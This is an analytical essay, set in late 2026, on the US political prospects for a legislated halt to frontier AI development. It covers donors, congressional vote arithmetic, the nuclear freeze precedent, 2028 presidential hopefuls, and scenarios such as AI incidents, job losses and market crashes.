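It is harder to tell whether Musk would accept a halt. In 2023 he signed the open letter in favor of a six-month pause and started xAI. In September 2026 he posted that Amodei was right to call for a slowdown. He might accept a pause that also stopped his competitors, but he has given hundreds of millions of dollars to Republicans, and President Trump opposes a pause.

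Crypto companies don't need more capable AI models, so Fairshake's donors could in principle accept a halt. They have no obvious reason to fund a campaign for one, though, and some bitcoin miners now earn money by renting their sites to AI companies. Andreessen and Horowitz also gave $70 million to crypto super PACs in the previous election, so the crypto and AI money partly comes from the same people.

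Anthropic might accept a pause if every company had to stop at once. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, it could presumably keep selling its existing models while saving the cost of training new ones. But its investors expect growth, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would limit that growth. Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect that even the rules Anthropic favors would benefit the company. Anthropic has given money to an organization that wants audits and transparency, and it seems unlikely to fund a campaign to end its own main line of research.

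The populist groups' donors have the least to lose. A halt would cost teachers and professors almost nothing directly, and Tomorrow Together's supporters mainly want Democrats to win. AI employees have more to lose because many own shares in their companies, though some have already endorsed the ban on superintelligence. The obstacle to these donors accepting a halt is that, by Gage's account, they object more to who controls AI than to the technology.

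Some funders support a halt, but they are mostly outside election politics. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, got most of its wealth from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. As an American charity, it may not campaign for or against candidates. Irreplaceable's campaign to halt frontier development has a seven-figure budget, less than half of what the two AI networks spent on Bores.

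A large Democratic donor with no stake in AI could change this fairly quickly. Bloomberg put more money into a single House primary than Leading the Future did, and he made his fortune selling financial data. Donors like him could pay for a campaign to stop frontier development without hurting their own businesses, but someone would first have to convince them that stricter rules are not enough.

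## What the new Congress and the 2028 primaries could change

Even with a rich donor, a campaign for a halt would have to win votes in Congress. When the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting independents such as Sanders who caucus with them. That majority is large by recent standards but too small to pass a law that Trump and most Republicans oppose.

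### The votes a halt would need

The table shows how many Republicans a bill would need at each step, including ending debate in the Senate, which takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. The last column covers the case where one Democrat in ten (26 representatives and 6 senators) votes no.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees | Republicans needed if one Democrat in ten refuses |
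|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 10 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 0 | 1 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 57 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 17 |

If Democrats win the three undecided House seats, the 31 falls to 28.

A Democratic Senate majority could remove the 60-vote requirement on its own, because it is a Senate rule, and both parties have already set it aside for judges. But the Constitution requires two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. While Trump is president, Democrats could give up a rule that protects them in the minority and still see him veto the bill.

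Congress can sometimes bypass a president's opposition by attaching a measure to a bill that has to pass. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it left in place a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits, and both chambers overrode him. Lawmakers tried to use this year's defense bill in a similar way to limit sales of advanced chips to China, and Johnson and Jeffries both supported the idea. Congress also questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about whether restricted chips had reached China. So the AI measure with the most support from both parties' leaders is meant to keep America ahead, and it would not restrict which models American companies train.

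### How many votes are available

An outright halt to frontier training lacks votes even among Democrats. At least 47 winning candidates for Congress campaigned for a federal data-center moratorium. Even if all of them would also vote to stop frontier training, which is doubtful, they would make up less than a quarter of the 218 votes that a bill needs in the House.

Many more Democrats want Congress to act on AI. In September, 107 House Democrats, about half of those in office at the time, asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan 2026, *Action, not vacation*). But a member who wanted only incident reports could have signed that letter.

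Newsweek's scorecard of members is more useful for comparing the parties than recorded votes, since the Senate's 2025 vote was about state laws and passed 99–1. On the scorecard's scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). On national security, which includes competition with China, Republicans average 4.4 and Democrats 3.9. The average Democrat is therefore sceptical of the industry but still wants America to compete, and supporting a halt would mean putting that scepticism ahead of competition.

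Newsweek bases the scores on votes, sponsored bills and public statements, and it did not rate anyone on support for a halt. It also rated members of the outgoing Congress, so the scores leave out dozens of new Democrats.

Hawley is the Republican senator most likely to vote for mandatory testing. Thune, the Republican leader, has at least worked on an AI bill with a Democrat. But Tillis, Marshall and Husted, who had each broken with the industry or with Trump on some AI issue, will all leave the Senate in January.

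In the House, the best sign of Republican interest is the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Nathaniel Moran of Texas chairs with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus says it wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. It has more than two dozen members. If half are Republicans, that makes perhaps a dozen, well short of the 31 needed to override a veto.

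I roughly estimate that a bill on audits and incident reports could win the four Republican senators needed to end debate. The eleven needed to override a Trump veto would be very hard to find. A halt has few, if any, known Republican votes.

### What the incoming leaders plan

Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has come about as close to asking for a slowdown as any party leader in Congress. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that in September he called for immediate action on "slowing things down", in line with what leading AI executives were then saying. A slowdown that the executives had agreed to would satisfy that request. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that in January 2026 advocacy groups on his own side complained that the leaders of his AI commission had deep ties to Big Tech.

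In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel on AI, a special committee that would handle the subject in one place. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor then reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. The dispute matters because AI bills can touch commerce, science, the courts and the armed forces, and a chair who dislikes a bill can often leave it in committee. But a select panel would mostly hold hearings unless the House gave it the power to write bills.

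Senate Democrats face the same choice. On December 1 they reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said where he stands. In 2024 he and three colleagues published an AI plan that recommended at least $32 billion a year for research and did not propose limits on training.

Investigating is the one thing Democrats can do without Republican votes or Trump's signature, because a majority can issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what members have promised, much of which concerns chip exports, surveillance and monopoly. For example, Casar and 36 colleagues asked the government to investigate Google over a plan to cut off its search engine in schools that disable AI for students.

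*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Casar has also promised to bring AI chief executives before Congress. Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents too. Hearings on that subject could do more to bring about a halt than any bill in this Congress, because subpoenaed companies may have to hand over test results the public has never seen.

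In December, the leading ideas for legislation were independent audits, incident reports and kill switches. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, so the government might at least learn when AI systems were doing most of the work of building their successors.

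### How a halt becomes an audit

If the 100 senators are ranked from most to least supportive of AI rules, with Democrats roughly at the top, the 60th senator is the fourth most supportive Republican and the 67th is the eleventh. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel called such members "pivots". If Trump would sign a bill, the 60th senator decides whether it passes. If he would veto it, the outcome depends on the 67th senator and the 290th House member, ranked the same way.

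A sponsor who starts with Sanders's bill and wants a law before 2029 therefore has to keep removing whatever the pivots dislike. The pause would probably go first, because Trump and Johnson both object to a moratorium. The power to refuse permission for a release would go next. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that would keep some of that power by letting the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. If that were removed too, the bill would be left with audits and incident reports, much of which the companies accepted in the White House accord.

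In September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

Campaigners make similar trades before they reach Congress. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that so many people could sign because the letter asks for preparation and not for a slowdown now, and that avoiding the word "pause" helped. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and would be much less likely to endorse a demand that they stop.

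Supporters of a halt reasonably object that this strategy of moderation doesn't reliably work. California's SB 1047 was fairly mild, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. A radical demand can also make a moderate one look more acceptable, so Sanders's bill may help Trahan's even if it never gets a vote.

### The campaign for a freeze

Irreplaceable is asking only for a halt, to keep that demand from shrinking in this way. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good legislation. The usual order is for lawmakers to pass safety rules first and consider a halt if the rules fail. Aroneanu also thinks politicians who want AI to develop unchecked know their position is untenable, and that when it breaks it will "break dramatically".

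The campaign's model is the nuclear freeze movement. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* traces it to 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought the public avoided campaigns that involved technical arguments about single weapons and asked only one side to stop. Activists put a freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts that Reagan carried, and 59% voted for it. Later freeze ballots covered about a third of the American electorate.

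Congress weakened the nuclear freeze movement's demand, even though a one-line demand is hard to weaken without anyone noticing. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but with an amendment that could end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month it voted to release money for a new missile, the MX. Democrats backed a freeze in their 1984 platform, and their nominee, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states, though the strong economy had more to do with that. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, so the movement may have helped to get arms control from a president who opposed a freeze.

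The nuclear freeze campaign is the best precedent for a party adopting a halt, and it suggests that a party can do so within four years. The comparison with AI is weaker in that Forsberg's freeze would have bound both superpowers, which gave supporters an answer to anyone who worried about the Soviet Union, and voters already knew what a nuclear bomb could do.

### Democrats who want to be president

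Most of the Democrats who may run in 2028 want to claim AI risk as their issue without endorsing a halt. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Coxon resigned after that, and several of the Democrats have since called for strict rules.

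Possible 2028 contenders have been talking about technology more. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of 21 of them from January to mid-October. Their mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. The consultants who did the analysis were working for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation. Their count included posts about data centers and banning phones in schools, so the rise doesn't measure concern about losing control of AI.

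The strategists who think Democrats lead on AI argue that voters began the cycle without a view on which party to trust, that Trump then sided with the industry, and that the party offering regulation should win voters over because voters in both parties like it. Rob Flaherty calls AI a former "jump ball" that now favors Democrats. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told a party conference in Denver in November that "we're watching the birth of a new political issue before our eyes". Both remarks are in ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Flaherty's group, Tomorrow Together, spent $6.5 million on the midterms and is now starting a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI.

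Flaherty has a product to promote, but polls on trust do show a modest Democratic lead. The case is weaker on how many votes that lead would win. At the same conference, Shor partly attributed the midterm victory to "Republicans staying home", according to The Free Press' *Welcome to the 2028 Democratic Primary* (2026), and those Republicans may vote in a presidential year.

Other Democrats are pushing the party toward different positions. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, union leaders told possible candidates to choose between unions and the machines, though they also hoped to build data centers, as Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports. Obama and Biden alumni have founded the American Innovation Policy Forum to define a center-left position before 2028, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).

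A primary could still force candidates to take a position on AI risk. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists eight leading possible candidates from both parties, including Ocasio-Cortez, who sponsors the ban on superintelligence. If she runs, a debate moderator can ask Newsom, Harris, Buttigieg and Ossoff whether they support her bill, and they would have to answer in front of voters who dislike the AI industry more than the general public does.

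### Republicans after the midterms

Vance is the Republican with the most to lose from a change of course. When AI executives asked for oversight in September, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse", meaning big companies might use regulation to shut out smaller ones. Stokel-Walker describes him as wary of corporate power but convinced that heavy regulation would help China.

Vance has begun to borrow the populists' language. In a speech at Samford University after the midterms, he said that God gave dominion over the earth to man and not to "a machine", and that AI would be fine as long as man is "in control of the robots". He then asked Congress for a law protecting free speech from AI, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. Republicans already feared AI censorship in 2024, and Vance has added a religious justification. This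 position would let him sound worried about AI in 2028 without supporting any rules on frontier training.

DeSantis has moved further from Trump on AI than any other likely candidate. He has been one of the most vocal Republican supporters of state regulation, and many people expect him to run again. Against Vance, he could argue that he tried to protect families as a conservative governor while Washington protected the companies. He hasn't called for a halt, though.

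Hawley is not on Stokel-Walker's list. His clearest signal is the moratorium he proposed a week after the election. His Senate term runs until January 2031, so he could run for president in 2028 without giving up his seat. If he doesn't run, he could still offer to support whichever candidate adopts his testing bill.

Republican campaign staff know that data centers are a problem for them. The Senate committee warned about data centers in its memo on Husted, and the party could respond by changing its policy or only its advertising. Vance's account of the defeat doesn't point towards a new policy. According to *’28 campaign most interesting one in decades* (Calmes, 2026), an opinion column that is very hostile to him, he blamed the war with Iran and the high energy prices that followed. That explanation leaves out data centers as a cause of higher electricity prices.

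### A serious AI incident

The events most likely to change these calculations are outside the candidates' control. The most dramatic would be an AI accident or attack that killed people. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the government on AI security, call this an "AI Chernobyl". In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they give the example of a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They expect Trump would then deal directly with Xi. A formal treaty seems hopeless to them because Senate ratification also takes a two-thirds vote and, they say, nobody yet has the technology to verify that China had stopped.

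In that case Republicans could become the party that halted AI, because a president can act in days and his party would mostly follow him. Sanders said in December that AI development should be considered a national emergency, but only a president can declare one. A smaller incident would probably help Democrats. If a few hundred people died and Trump played it down, Democratic advertisements would quote the word "hoax".

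Network failures this autumn hit air traffic control and banks and stoked fears of AI-powered attacks, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Those fears are not evidence that AI caused the failures. Maddie Kriger of Tomorrow Together said her group was preparing for "more and worse AI incidents in the next year". The new House caucus plans to work out the causes of incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Speed would matter because public alarm about AI in September had partly faded by October.

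### Visible job losses

If AI visibly put many people out of work, voters would probably blame the president's party first, as they do for most economic trouble. Democrats also have union support. After every large layoff, opponents would repeat Vance's statement that AI will never replace human beings. Hawley and DeSantis could benefit too, because they could say they had warned their party.

One early sign is that the share of Americans under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55%, even though 66% have used a chatbot, according to Newsweek's figures in *Media Monitor*. But The Economist does not expect mass job losses in 2027, according to RMF24's *Te dwa zjawiska zdefiniują 2027 rok*, a Polish summary of its forecast.

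Job losses would be more likely to lead to taxes on AI companies, retraining or limits on layoffs than to a halt to AI development. A politician could argue for a halt by saying that the next model will take another million jobs, but people who have just lost their jobs will probably want help paying rent before they want a treaty.

### A market fall blamed on Democrats

A crash in AI shares could move the issue towards Republicans. If a Democratic House passed a bill to pause AI and the shares fell the next day, Trump could tell everyone with a retirement account that Democrats caused it. Voters might not care that the bill would never have become law.

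Nvidia's losses in November show how large such a fall could be. After Huang resigned, the company lost roughly $1 trillion in value according to Lau and colleagues, or $1.76 trillion according to International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). The two figures may cover different days. Nvidia regained about $950 billion when the board brought him back under pressure from Trump. AI safety rules played no part in this, but Trump's reaction suggests how he would treat anyone he could blame for a crash.

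Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, reporting a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. If pension funds buy shares in companies like this, a halt to AI development will cost voters money directly.

If prices fell before Congress had passed anything, Democrats could instead blame Trump for inflating a bubble. House Democrats have already drafted a resolution against government bailouts for AI companies. A crash would by itself slow frontier training, because the companies would have less money to spend, and it might make a legal halt seem unnecessary.

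In October more than two dozen researchers proposed an AI pause of perhaps ten years, designed so that markets could survive it. It would be enforced by making chips that can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones, so chipmakers would still have something to sell and people could keep using AI. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, described the plan to Nautilus. Congress would have to make it mandatory.

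### Trump's departure

Trump's departure in January 2029 would change the number of Republican votes needed more than any of the other events. With a president willing to sign a halt and the same 56 Democratic senators, supporters would need four Republicans instead of eleven. They would need none if Democrats set aside the 60-vote rule, and the difficulty would then be persuading Democrats.

It would also free Republicans to change their minds about AI. A nominee who didn't have to fear the president's posts could adopt Hawley's testing bill or DeSantis's state rules. That may take longer than the election calendar suggests, because Trump will probably want to choose his successor and punish candidates who displease him, as Calmes expects. An early sign would be a Republican candidate other than DeSantis criticising Trump on AI during 2027. The Economist, according to RMF24's summary, already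 sees his movement declining and the party dividing.

Democrats would lose their most useful opponent, and a Republican nominee who accepted audits would be harder to attack. If a Democrat won, the new president would start receiving briefings on China's progress and would be held responsible for the stock market. Hawley, with two years left in his term, could then attack that president for letting the AI companies continue.
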